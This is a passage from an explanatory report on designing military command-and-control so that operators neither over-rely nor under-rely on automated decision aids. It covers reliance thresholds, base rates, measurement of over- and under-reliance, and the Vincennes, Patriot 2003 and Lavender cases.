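# Designing Military Command and Control to Prevent Over-Reliance and Under-Reliance on Autonomous Systems

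## Command and control, machine advice and the two reliance errors

Command and control (C2) consists of the people, procedures and systems through which a commander directs forces. A C2 system collects reports from sensors and troops, builds a picture of the situation, helps the commander choose what to do, and carries orders to the units that act. Software has been part of this work for decades, and it now identifies objects, ranks threats, nominates targets, drafts plans and steers uncrewed vehicles. The people who work with it can accept its output when it is wrong or reject it when it is right. A remedy for one error can easily make the other worse.

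Officers often describe C2 as a loop with four phases, devised by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd: observe, orient, decide and act. *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2007) explains that the side that completes the loop faster gains a growing advantage, because the slower side keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. This is a large part of why armed forces want decision aids, which military sources also call decision-support systems (DSS). A decision aid is software that gives an operator an identification, warning, recommendation or plan. The need for speed also makes over-reliance tempting, because checking the aid uses up some of the time it saved.

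### One air track, from radar to missile

Suppose an aircraft, labelled track 27, appears on radar 90 kilometres from an air base, heads straight for the base and does not answer radio queries. It could be a bomber or an airliner with a broken transponder. If it is flying at airliner speed, the crew of the base's air-defence unit has about seven minutes to find out which. The steps that follow are those Roux and van Vuuren describe for a ground-based air-defence system.

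In the first stage, detection, each radar turns its echoes into a track while a sensor operator monitors it, and software then fuses the tracks from all the sensors into a single "system track". Hardly anyone thinks of this fusion as machine advice. Mayer (2023) writes in *Trusting machine intelligence* that users often fail to notice algorithms at this level because they are so deeply embedded in the equipment.

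Next, a person or machine has to identify track 27. An operator called the air picture manager sees the system track and the result of the "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a coded radio challenge that friendly transponders answer. This operator can change the track's recorded hostility, aircraft type or number of aircraft. *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2017) distinguishes two main ways to identify an aircraft. Positive identification relies on physical evidence such as an IFF reply, a visual sighting or a known point of origin. Procedural identification relies on behaviour. Crews assume that an aircraft is friendly while it keeps to the airspace rules, and may assume that it is hostile if it breaks them and nothing else identifies it. Track 27 is breaking the rules, so it could be labelled hostile before anyone has evidence of what it is.

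Some weapon systems can assign the label automatically, among them the Patriot missile system and ships with the Aegis combat system. The Joint Chiefs credit automatic identification with cutting workload and saving time in a crowded sky. They also warn that it can lead to friendly fire and attacks on civilians, or to "inadvertent protection for the enemy". So a wrong label can do harm in either direction. (The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* dates a newer edition of this joint doctrine to April 2023.)

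Typically, only tracks labelled hostile or unknown go on to the third step, threat evaluation. Software ranks each aircraft by its capability to do damage and its apparent intent. Capability is fairly easy to judge from the aircraft's weapons, distance and formation size. Intent is much harder, since it means inferring a pilot's purpose from speed, heading, altitude and radar emissions. The software then proposes weapons, either by working down the list and giving each threat the best one available, or by looking for the best assignment across all the threats at once.

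The fire control operator receives the ranked list and the proposals and decides whether to order an engagement. If the order goes out, the operator of a missile or gun unit tracks the aircraft and fires, and reports on the result start the loop again. A person makes the decision here, but Roux and van Vuuren note that the same functions often run fully automatically on warships defending themselves against missiles. How much authority the machine should have at each step is therefore a design choice.

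The fire control operator who accepts a weapon proposal for track 27 also accepts the fusion, identity label and ranking on which it is based. Mayer makes a similar point about military AI in general, that trust in decision support depends on trust in the processing of sensor data. Worse, if an earlier step has wrongly marked a bomber as friendly, the operator may receive no advice about it.

### What is in use in 2026

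Militaries automated air defence early because it leaves so little time to respond. Similar software has since spread to selecting targets on the ground. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) distinguishes older rule-based aids, which always give the same output for the same input, from newer ones that learn statistical patterns from large volumes of data. The steps from input to output in the newer aids are often hard to follow. An operator can learn the quirks of a fixed rule much more easily than those of a learned model.

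The best-documented current example is the US military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It began in 2017 as a project to sort drone footage with computer vision. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that by this year's war the system combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery and intercepted communications in one picture, helped to identify targets, picked out the friendly unit best placed to strike, and generated courses of action that included the direction of attack and the munitions. A commander could go from target to strike plan by clicking on a screen. The Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

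Use of Maven is growing fast. Officials said it had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 in September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). They also said it had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. That figure does not separate the targets Maven nominated from those it only displayed, so it is evidence of the pace of strikes but not of how much anyone relied on Maven. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

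Language models have entered staff work through the same program, Maven, which gained Anthropic's model Claude in late 2024. Klare writes that commanders could then ask for target lists by category, rank them by importance, and have the system review damage reports and produce new lists within minutes. The US government has since barred Anthropic from military work, and OpenAI and other companies have taken over its role. Officers are supposed to review every target before a strike, but Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House fears that approval "could end up just being a mere formality". That worry grew after a US missile hit a school in Minab, although it is unclear whether AI played any part in that strike.

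Ukraine's forces use Delta, a battle-management system that puts reports from drones, satellites, sensors and troops on a shared digital map. Its operators must first judge whether a symbol on the map matches what is on the ground, the same problem as at the start of track 27. Software-generated courses of action raise a different problem, because there is no single correct answer to check a plan against. In 2023 Mayer described the idea of generating them mainly as a concept, citing Mosaic Warfare, a scheme from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in which human commanders choose among options produced by software. Maven now does a version of this in war.

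### Trust, reliance and the ways they fail

Writers on these systems use a handful of terms loosely, and sometimes use one for another. Track 27 helps to keep them apart.

| Term | Meaning | On track 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | An operator's attitude towards a machine, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire | The fire control operator rates the identification software six out of seven for dependability |
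| Reliance | What the operator does with the machine's output: follow it, check it or reject it | The operator asks for a second radar reading before acting on the label |
| Over-reliance | Following or failing to check a machine when the available evidence warrants rejecting or checking it | The label reads "hostile" and the operator fires, although civil controllers have just reported an airliner with a dead transponder |
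| Under-reliance | Rejecting or ignoring a machine when following it would have been the better choice | The label correctly reads "hostile", the operator dismisses it, and the bomber reaches the base |
| Automation bias: error of commission | Letting the output replace one's own search for evidence, and so acting on wrong advice | The operator never contacts the civil controllers and fires at the airliner because of the label |
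| Automation bias: error of omission | Letting the output replace one's own search for evidence, and so missing what the machine missed | The software leaves the bomber off the threat list, and nobody looks at the radar picture |
| Algorithm aversion | Rejecting advice because it comes from an algorithm, even when it is at least as good as the alternative | The operator dismisses the software's label but would have accepted the same label from a human radar controller |

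Over-reliance and under-reliance are behaviors. Automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies that help explain them, but other factors can too. For example, an operator with nine tracks to handle may skip a check for lack of time, even without particularly trusting the software.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". They wrote that disuse is commonly caused by false alarms, which often arise because designers set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. They also described "abuse", in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever work remains. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so correcting an operator's error may require changes by designers or managers.

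Both errors occur in civilian work, and Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators at some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Both errors can also occur in the same workplace. *A Framework of Automation Use* (2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, started from research in which operators often under-used automated aids and often over-relied on them.

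Lee and See's most useful point is that trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes what the operator intends to do, and circumstances determine whether the operator does it. For example, an operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on. Some evidence supports the distinction. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while the others caught 18.7%. Using the questionnaire to predict over-reliance would therefore have identified the wrong people.

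*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) departs from this usage by listing willingness to act on a system's advice among the behavioural measures of trust. In Lee and See's terms, that is closer to reliance. A claim that a display "raised trust" may therefore mean that operators felt better about the machine or that they followed its advice more often, and neither shows that they followed it at the right times.

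### Why designers have to treat both errors at once

A hypothetical example shows how reducing one reliance error can increase the other. An aid labels 100 unknown aircraft, 90 of them correctly. The operator follows 90% of the labels but cannot tell the correct ones from the wrong ones, and so on average follows 81 correct labels and 9 wrong ones, and rejects 9 correct and 1 wrong. The designers then add a warning that the software makes mistakes. The operator becomes warier and follows only 70% of the labels, still without being able to tell them apart. On average, the operator now follows 7 wrong labels instead of 9, but rejects 27 correct labels instead of 9.

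Suppose the designers instead show which sensor readings conflict with each label, and the operator uses this to follow 85 of the correct labels and only 3 of the wrong ones. Both errors fall, but the operator follows 88 labels, almost as many as the 90 at the start. A manager who looked only at the overall acceptance rate would think the new display had made almost no difference.

The warning is still worth having if a wrong acceptance does more than nine times as much harm as a wrong rejection, because it prevents two wrong acceptances and causes eighteen wrong rejections. Formal rules for when to follow advice rest on comparisons of this kind. Over-reliance can also stop a crew from shooting when it should. An operator who follows software that wrongly labels a bomber "friendly" lets the bomber through. Rejecting a correct "friendly" label on a returning fighter may kill the pilot, so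 general scepticism towards the machine does not make a crew generally cautious with its missiles.

Lee and See's terms describe what the better display achieved. Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's capability, and distrust falls short of it. Trust can be calibrated on average but wrong in particular cases, so they add two properties. *Resolution* is how finely trust separates levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in the machine's performance barely changes the operator's trust. *Specificity* is whether trust is tied to a particular function and moment. An operator whose trust is highly specific might trust the software's tracking more than its assessment of intent, and trust both less under jamming. Calibrated reliance applies the same idea to behaviour. The operator adjusts how readily they follow the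 machine in each case, according to how likely it is to be right and how serious an error would be.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) sorts the places where designers can intervene into the user, the technical design and the organisation, and all three matter for under-reliance as well. Designers can decide which steps the machine performs, which need a person's approval, and whether that division can change during a mission. They can also decide what the interface shows of the machine's reasoning and confidence, and how readily it sounds an alarm. Organisations can require checks before an operator acts, such as a second source of identification for track 27. They can train crews on the machine's actual errors, so that operators learn where it fails. They can also test people and software together, both before and after fielding. These tests need to include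 good advice as well as bad, because a crew that rejected everything would score perfectly on a trial made up only of wrong labels.

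## When machine advice should be followed, and how reliance is measured

Judging whether an operator is over-reliant requires a standard for when to follow the machine. For an identification label, that standard depends on the probability that the label is correct and on how much harm would result from wrongly accepting or wrongly rejecting it.

### The threshold for acting on a label

Suppose the software labels track 27 "hostile" and the fire control operator must either engage it or hold fire. Let $p$ be the probability that the aircraft really is hostile, given the label and everything else the operator knows. Engaging an aircraft that is not hostile costs $C_F$ (F for false alarm). Failing to engage a hostile one costs $C_M$ (M for miss). Correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost of engaging is then $(1-p)C_F$, and the expected cost of holding fire is $pC_M$. Engaging is the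 better choice when $(1-p)C_F < pC_M$, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If shooting down an airliner is nine times as bad as letting a bomber through, the threshold is 90%. If letting the bomber through is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%, and the rule can favour firing even when the label is probably wrong. Rules of engagement can still forbid firing in that case.

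Operators usually have a third option, which is to check the label. Suppose a check always gives the right answer but the delay causes a loss of $K$. The check is worth making when $K$ is smaller than both $(1-p)C_F$ and $pC_M$, the expected losses from the two immediate choices. Checks are most useful on doubtful labels, because when $p$ is close to 0 or 1, one of those expected losses is tiny and the check is rarely worth the delay.

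### Why one aid deserves two kinds of reliance

An aid's advertised accuracy differs from $p$. Suppose an aid labels 95% of hostile aircraft "hostile" (95% sensitivity) and 95% of the others "not hostile" (95% specificity), and that 2% of tracks are hostile. Out of 1,000 tracks, 20 are hostile, and the aid labels 19 of them "hostile". It also gives that label to 49 of the 980 harmless tracks, so only 19 of the 68 tracks labelled "hostile" are hostile, about 28%. Of the 932 tracks labelled "not hostile", 931 are harmless, about 99.9%.

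In general, with sensitivity $s$, specificity $c$ and a share $b$ of hostile tracks (the base rate), the probability that a "hostile" label is right is

$$p = \frac{sb}{sb + (1-c)(1-b)}.$$

An operator with no other information should therefore engage on a "hostile" label only if a miss is more than about 2.6 times as bad as a false engagement. The same operator should hold fire on a "not hostile" label unless a miss is more than 931 times as bad. Accepting every "not hostile" label at once and questioning every "hostile" one is close to the best way to rely on this aid, though it may look inconsistent.

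The 28% is also a long way from fixed. In a raid where 30% of tracks are hostile, the same software's "hostile" labels are right about 89% of the time, and a crew that learned on quiet nights to doubt them will now doubt them too much. Further evidence works the same way. If a second source with the same accuracy also indicates "hostile", the original 28% rises to about 88%, provided that the two sources err independently. Two programs fed by the same faulty radar do not. (Designers can also trade missed threats against false alarms by moving the alarm threshold, which a later section covers.)

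Even people who do this kind of reasoning for a living find it hard. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard medical example, a mammogram with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity in a population where 1% of women have breast cancer. Only about 7% of the women who test positive have the disease. Physicians asked for that figure often give the test's sensitivity instead. An operator who reads "95% accurate" in a manual and treats each "hostile" label as 95% certain makes the same mistake.

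### Two error rates

Reliance shows only where the operator and the machine disagree. If an operator already thinks that track 27 is hostile and the label agrees, nobody can tell from the decision to fire whether the label had any influence. For this reason Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a person's level of reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. Among those disagreements, two rates describe the two errors:

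- The over-reliance rate is the number of times the operator followed wrong advice, divided by all the wrong advice that contradicted the operator.
- The under-reliance rate is the number of times the operator rejected right advice, divided by all the right advice that contradicted the operator.

Suppose two groups of operators each disagree with the aid in 100 cases. In every case the operator first judged the track harmless and the aid then labelled it hostile. The label is right 70 times and wrong 30 times. Group A follows 60 of the right labels and 15 of the wrong ones. Group B is warier and follows 35 of the right labels and 3 of the wrong ones. The table adds two more groups for comparison, and in its last column a wrong acceptance counts five times as much as a wrong rejection.

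| | Right labels followed (of 70) | Wrong labels followed (of 30) | Under-reliance rate | Over-reliance rate | Correct decisions | Cost at 5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 15 | 14% | 50% | 75 | 85 |
| Group B | 35 | 3 | 50% | 10% | 62 | 50 |
| Always follow | 70 | 30 | 0% | 100% | 70 | 150 |
| Never follow | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 30 | 70 |

Group A makes more correct decisions, 75 against 62, but group B does much better if a wrong acceptance counts five times as much as a wrong rejection. Group B's 3 wrong acceptances and 35 wrong rejections then add up to 50 penalty points, while group A's 15 and 10 add up to 85. Group B does better whenever a wrong acceptance counts slightly more than twice as much as a wrong rejection, or higher.

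Guo and colleagues set a minimum standard for useful teamwork, which is to do better than both always taking the machine's answer and always keeping one's own. If all errors count equally, group B fails that standard, because following every label would have given 70 correct decisions. If errors are weighted five to one, group A fails it and would have done less harm with the aid switched off. Under the threshold rule, an operator should follow a label at that weighting only if it is more than 83% likely to be right. In these disagreements the labels are right 70% of the time, so following any of them makes sense only for an operator who can tell which ones are more likely to be right.

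Guo and colleagues also separate the correct decisions a group loses by following too many or too few recommendations from those it loses by following the wrong ones. Suppose, generously, that the information on the screen was enough to tell every right label from every wrong one. Group A, which followed 75 labels, could then have followed all 70 right ones and only 5 wrong ones, making 95 correct decisions. It therefore lost 5 decisions by following slightly too many labels and 20 by choosing badly among them. Group B followed 38 labels and could have made at most 68 correct decisions at that rate, so it lost 32 by following too few and only 6 by choosing badly. Group A's main problem is telling good labels from bad, which urging its operators to be more careful would not address. Group B's operators are already good at that and mostly need to follow more labels.

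A count of right and wrong outcomes can still be unfair to an operator. Someone who follows a label that the evidence makes 95% likely to be right will be wrong one time in twenty, and each of those cases counts as an error in the over-reliance rate, so a perfect score on both the over-reliance and under-reliance rates is impossible in most real tests. Partly for this reason, Guo and colleagues object to the usual scoring and compare people's performance with the best possible using the same information.

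The two rates can move in opposite directions even when the machine's accuracy stays the same. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, using two AI aids in turn. Each aid gave 30 right and 30 wrong answers, but the researchers had trained one on data with too many dengue cases, so it diagnosed dengue far too often. Participants using that aid kept a correct answer despite wrong advice 75% of the time, compared with 58% for the balanced aid. They switched from a wrong answer to right advice only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced aid. The researchers think some participants noticed the bias and began ignoring the aid altogether, much as operators do after too many false alarms.

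### What the easier measures miss

Many studies and nearly all program briefings report simpler measures than the two rates. The simplest is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the machine's output. An operator and an aid that each identify 90% of tracks correctly will agree on at least 80% of them, even if the operator never looks at the aid.

The switching rate is better because it counts only disagreements. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) defines it as the share of initial disagreements in which the user changes to the system's answer. Group A's switching rate is 75%. But a group that followed 45 right labels and all 30 wrong ones would also score 75%, and would make 45 correct decisions instead of 75. For advice on a continuous scale, such as a predicted impact point, researchers use a related measure, weight of advice, which records how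 far a person's estimate moves towards the machine's. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes both as measures of how much people rely on AI, and says it is harder to measure whether they rely on it appropriately.

Researchers can also watch what operators do before they decide: where they look, how long they take, and whether they open the raw sensor data. An operator who never checks anything will have a flawless record for as long as the aid happens to be right, and only the absence of checks reveals the problem. But checking behavior is easy to misread. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) takes quick responses to imply greater trust and slow ones to imply a wish to evaluate first. Yet in the 2% example, quickly accepting a "not hostile" label is the right response, and an operator may study the radar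 picture for a minute and still follow the wrong label.

A combined score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet people overrode wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. If most of the advice is right, a combined score can rise simply because people follow more of all of it. Reporting results separately for right and wrong advice shows whether this has happened.

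*Explain To Decide* (2023) points out that judging whether reliance is appropriate requires knowing the relative accuracy of the human and the machine. Suppose a crew follows 80% of an aid's labels. That is probably too many if the labels are right half the time and the crew's own judgement is better, and too few if the labels are right 99% of the time. Without these facts, a study can show how often people use an aid, or that their use differs from their stated trust, but not that their use is miscalibrated. Measuring accuracy also requires knowing the right answers, which are harder to get in wartime when an operator rejects a nomination. Investigators may eventually learn that a strike hit the wrong target, but if nothing is struck, often nobody finds out whether the nomination was right.

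In a laboratory, researchers can set the correct answers in advance and so check whether people were right to follow a machine's advice. Blaha, Lebiere and colleagues, in *Cognitive Mechanisms for Calibrating Trust and Reliance on Automation*, analysed a task in which 16 people searched drone imagery for an objective. On each trial they chose between an automated pointer that was right 70% of the time and a "commander" pointer that was always right but took five seconds to appear. The screen showed how old the automation's data was, how many sensors it had, or both, and participants could learn from this when the automated pointer would fail. They mostly chose well between the two pointers, but their judgement was worse once they had picked the automated one. When they declined to follow its arrow, the arrow was wrong only about a quarter of the time, so most of these rejections were under-reliance.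 On average they also overestimated how reliable the automation was, so asking their opinion of it would have suggested over-reliance.

### Stated trust and actual use

Questionnaires remain a cheap and common way to evaluate how people work with a machine. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory study, tested how well they predict behaviour. The participants were 17 Army aviators with an average of almost 2,200 flight hours. Each flew four trials of about five minutes on a desktop simulation, doing four jobs at once: monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. They could switch on automation for any job themselves or accept a prompt that appeared when their performance dropped. The automation was about 70% reliable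 in two of the trials and 90% in the other two. The aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general attitude to automation beforehand, and one about their trust in this system after each trial.

Aviators who were generally more trusting on one questionnaire also rated this system higher on the other. But neither questionnaire predicted how long the aviators kept the automation on (p above 0.48 in every test, where researchers usually look for less than 0.05), how often they switched it on unprompted, or whether they accepted the prompts. The job being automated mattered far more. Out of 68 opportunities for each job (17 aviators, four trials), they switched the automation on unprompted 59 times for resource management and 51 times for tracking, but only 25 times for communications and 24 for system monitoring. They also accepted more prompts when they reported a heavier workload.

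With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate link, because a simple correlation in a sample that size has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. Larger studies have found one. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had 72 students use an imperfect aid to steer a simulated ship away from collisions, and found a correlation of 0.45 between trust in the aid and compliance with its advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a similar correlation of 0.425 between people's stated reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its advice. Correlations of that size account for about a fifth of the variation in behaviour. However, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed earlier studies in *The relationship of trust and dependence* and found that the average correlation across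 people was quite low. These results suggest that stated trust partly predicts what an operator will do, but far too weakly to replace observing the operator's behaviour.

People's reliance on an aid can also change without a significant change in their reported trust. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked people whether an image contained more blue or more orange squares, showed them an aid's answer, and let them change their own. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Among the 80 people analysed, switching to the aid's answer tended to increase in the first group and decrease in the second. Trust ratings, collected every ten trials, did not change significantly in either group.

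Ranes and colleagues measured how much Army aviators used automation, not whether each use was the right choice, so their result does not prove that aviators use automation badly. The aviators used the automation about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%, which looks like poor calibration but could have been sensible if both versions outperformed a pilot with four jobs to do. Scores were about one point higher for every extra 10% of the time the automation was on, and the researchers suggest that the aviators considered both versions good enough. The study also shows that operator control and well-timed prompts affect how much people use automation. The researchers' suggestion that these may improve calibration remains a hypothesis, because the study did not score whether each use was right.

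### Current practice

Research on AI advice has started to measure both over-reliance and under-reliance, but under-reliance less often. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively, selected from 729 search results. Thirteen reported a measure of over-reliance and only eight a measure of under-reliance. About ten used the same pair of measures as von Felten and colleagues, which covers both errors. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, which cannot show whether people judged the advice well or simply had a good aid.

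Studies define over-reliance and under-reliance differently enough to make comparisons risky. The formulas that Raees and Papangelis list for both divide by all disagreements, whether the advice was right or wrong. By that method, group A's over-reliance is 15% instead of 50%, and it would fall further if the aid improved, even if operators accepted the remaining errors just as often. Other studies count every final decision that matches wrong advice as over-reliance, including cases in which the operator had already made the same mistake alone.

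Twenty of the 22 studies recorded people's own answers before showing them the AI's, which makes it possible to calculate the two rates. Command post operators normally see a track and its label together, so a military test has to add an unaided first judgement. This extra step may change how people treat the advice. Holland and colleagues suspected that it had when their trust ratings differed from those of an earlier experiment without the step.

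The studies also tell us little about trained crews who have minutes to decide and lives at stake. Twenty used lay people or crowd workers, on tasks that included judging hotel reviews and classifying birds, and seven simulated the AI. Evidence about such crews has to come from military experiments, including one from West Point that reports error counts. Raees and Papangelis also note that the measures depend on a fixed right answer, which much generative AI output lacks. Evaluators therefore cannot apply them unchanged to the courses of action that Maven generates.

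## How reliance went wrong in fielded systems

Field incidents show how trained crews act under real pressure, but investigators must reconstruct them from data tapes, interviews and sometimes leaks. In the best-documented military cases, the trouble usually began with an outdated record, a loose rule or a badly placed number, well before an operator had to decide whether to trust the system.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

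On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas. Airliners and military jets shared the airport. About seven minutes after takeoff, the ship fired two missiles at the Airbus, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US Navy's investigation that summer, had access to the ship's data tapes. They show that the Aegis combat system measured the flight correctly but never concluded that it was an airliner. The aircraft was climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and sending an identification code of the kind that airliners use, but military aircraft can send such codes too. The crew labeled the track "unknown, assumed enemy", as was routine for aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas. The tapes therefore don't support the common account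 that the crew ignored a correct identification by Aegis, which would make this a case of under-reliance.

The crew's picture of the flight differed from the tapes on two points, and may have been confused by a third:

| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew believed or may have confused | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altitude | A steady climb | The aircraft was descending towards the ship | Operators had to read altitude as a bare number on a small display |
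| Identification signal | A code of the kind airliners use | A military code that they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters | An operator was still querying the area around the airport |
| Track number | 4474 at first, then 4131 | A question about 4474 may have brought an answer about another aircraft | The system had reused the old number |

The large screens in the ship's combat information centre showed each track's position and heading but not its altitude. Operators had to read the altitude from a small console display, and could tell whether the aircraft was climbing or diving only by comparing the current number with the last one they remembered. In the final minutes, operators called out that the aircraft was descending, so the captain, Will Rogers, heard reports that described an attack.

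The equipment also contributed to the identification error. An operator checking for military codes had to place a "range gate" over the area being checked, and the gate stayed there when the aircraft moved on. Fogarty concluded that the operator had probably left it over Bandar Abbas for about 90 seconds and picked up a brief reply from a military aircraft at the airport.

The explanation based on the track number is the most speculative of the three. *Vincennes* and the nearby frigate *Sides* had each numbered the flight, and when their data link merged the two tracks, it kept the frigate's number, 4131. The number *Vincennes* had used, 4474, later went to a different aircraft. Fisher and Kingma, who studied the case in 2001 as a failure of data quality, suggest that when Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, someone may have correctly described that other aircraft, which was descending. This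 reconstruction would explain the altitude error.

Fogarty put more weight on stress and expectation. Once someone had reported an F-14, he thought, operators unconsciously bent later information to fit, a process he called "scenario fulfillment". They had reason to fear missing an attack, since an Iraqi jet had killed 37 sailors on USS *Stark* the year before. One officer did warn that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and a crew member searched the airline timetable but missed Flight 655, which had left 27 minutes late. The commander of *Sides* judged the same aircraft to be no threat, though his ship was not in a gun battle.

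The Fogarty report mostly describes people who misread the altitude or passed on a wrong one while thinking they were following the system. Under-reliance would have meant reading the climb on the display and refusing to believe it, so telling the crew to trust Aegis more would not have helped. They arguably trusted one part of it too much, by treating a momentary identification reply as strong evidence. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended showing altitude on the large screens, which addresses the fault much more directly than trying to change the crew's attitude.

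### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Fifteen years later, US Army crews in the invasion of Iraq had almost the opposite problem. Their Patriot system, which defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles, did identify the track, but incorrectly, and the crews acted on that identification.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet on its way back to base, killing both airmen. The computer had classified the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery's crew saw the symbol for one coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification query and got no reply, probably because the Tornado's transponder had failed. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

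The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, criticised the classification rule as too broad. The rule covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have, so a descending friendly jet could match it. The board also thought the computer would probably have reclassified the track if the crew had waited, because the Tornado's flight path was about to change. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats and did not teach crews to recognise false alarms. The battery was also waiting for some of its communications equipment, which made it harder to get a second opinion from headquarters.

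The second shootdown involved automatic mode more directly. On 2 April, Patriot operators saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile, but there was none. Paul Scharre reconstructs the next minutes in *Army of None* (2018). Crews had kept their launchers on standby as a precaution since the loss of the Tornado. An officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending to prepare for a possible engagement but not to authorize firing. One battery's system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as its launchers were ready. The missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

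Patriot also successfully engaged ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars in a fully automatic mode, with operators only monitoring it, according to *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report. The report attributes an "unacceptable number" of friendly-fire engagements to misclassified tracks. A crew's general level of trust in Patriot could not be right for both jobs, because the system was good at engaging ballistic missiles but bad at classifying tracks.

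The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view in its 2005 review, describing Patriot's operating procedures as largely automatic and noting that operators had learned to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false missile labels, so nearly a third of its missile labels would have been wrong. This is the base-rate problem again, and no crew could have discovered it by watching a system that seemed almost always right.

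John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who has worked on Patriot for much of its history, looked further into the crews' role. In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air-defence school had asked for help with operators' lack of vigilance and uncritical trust. Hawley and colleagues argue that automation had turned operators into supervisors, which is a different job and tends to cost them both practised skill and awareness of the situation. They add that nobody understood well what this job consisted of or how to prepare people for it. On this view it is unfair to blame the Tornado's loss on a gullible crew, since the crew did roughly what the Army had taught it to do. (A later section covers the retraining that followed.)

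The shift towards distrust began during the war. Commanders had put the launchers on standby, and within days of the first shootdown an F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft. The Defense Science Board later recommended more operator oversight and control. These events suggest that people in and around the system trusted it less, but they do not establish that crews began to reject correct missile warnings, which neither official review measured. The standby order shows how a precaution against over-reliance can create another way for the same accident to happen, because it added a step, "ready", whose meaning depended on a mode setting elsewhere.

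### Lavender in Gaza

There is no official investigation of the Israeli system Lavender comparable to Fogarty's, only journalists' interviews and the army's denials. Yuval Abraham of the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* published the main account in April 2024, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. They said Lavender used surveillance data, such as contacts and phone use, to score people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Early in the war, it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants.

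By this account, the officers who approved strikes received a name and did not have to review the raw intelligence behind it. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm it was a man. The army had allowed officers to adopt the lists wholesale after checking a sample of several hundred names by hand and finding about 90% of them correct. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes personnel as a "rubber stamp" for a system that was wrong as much as 10% of the time.

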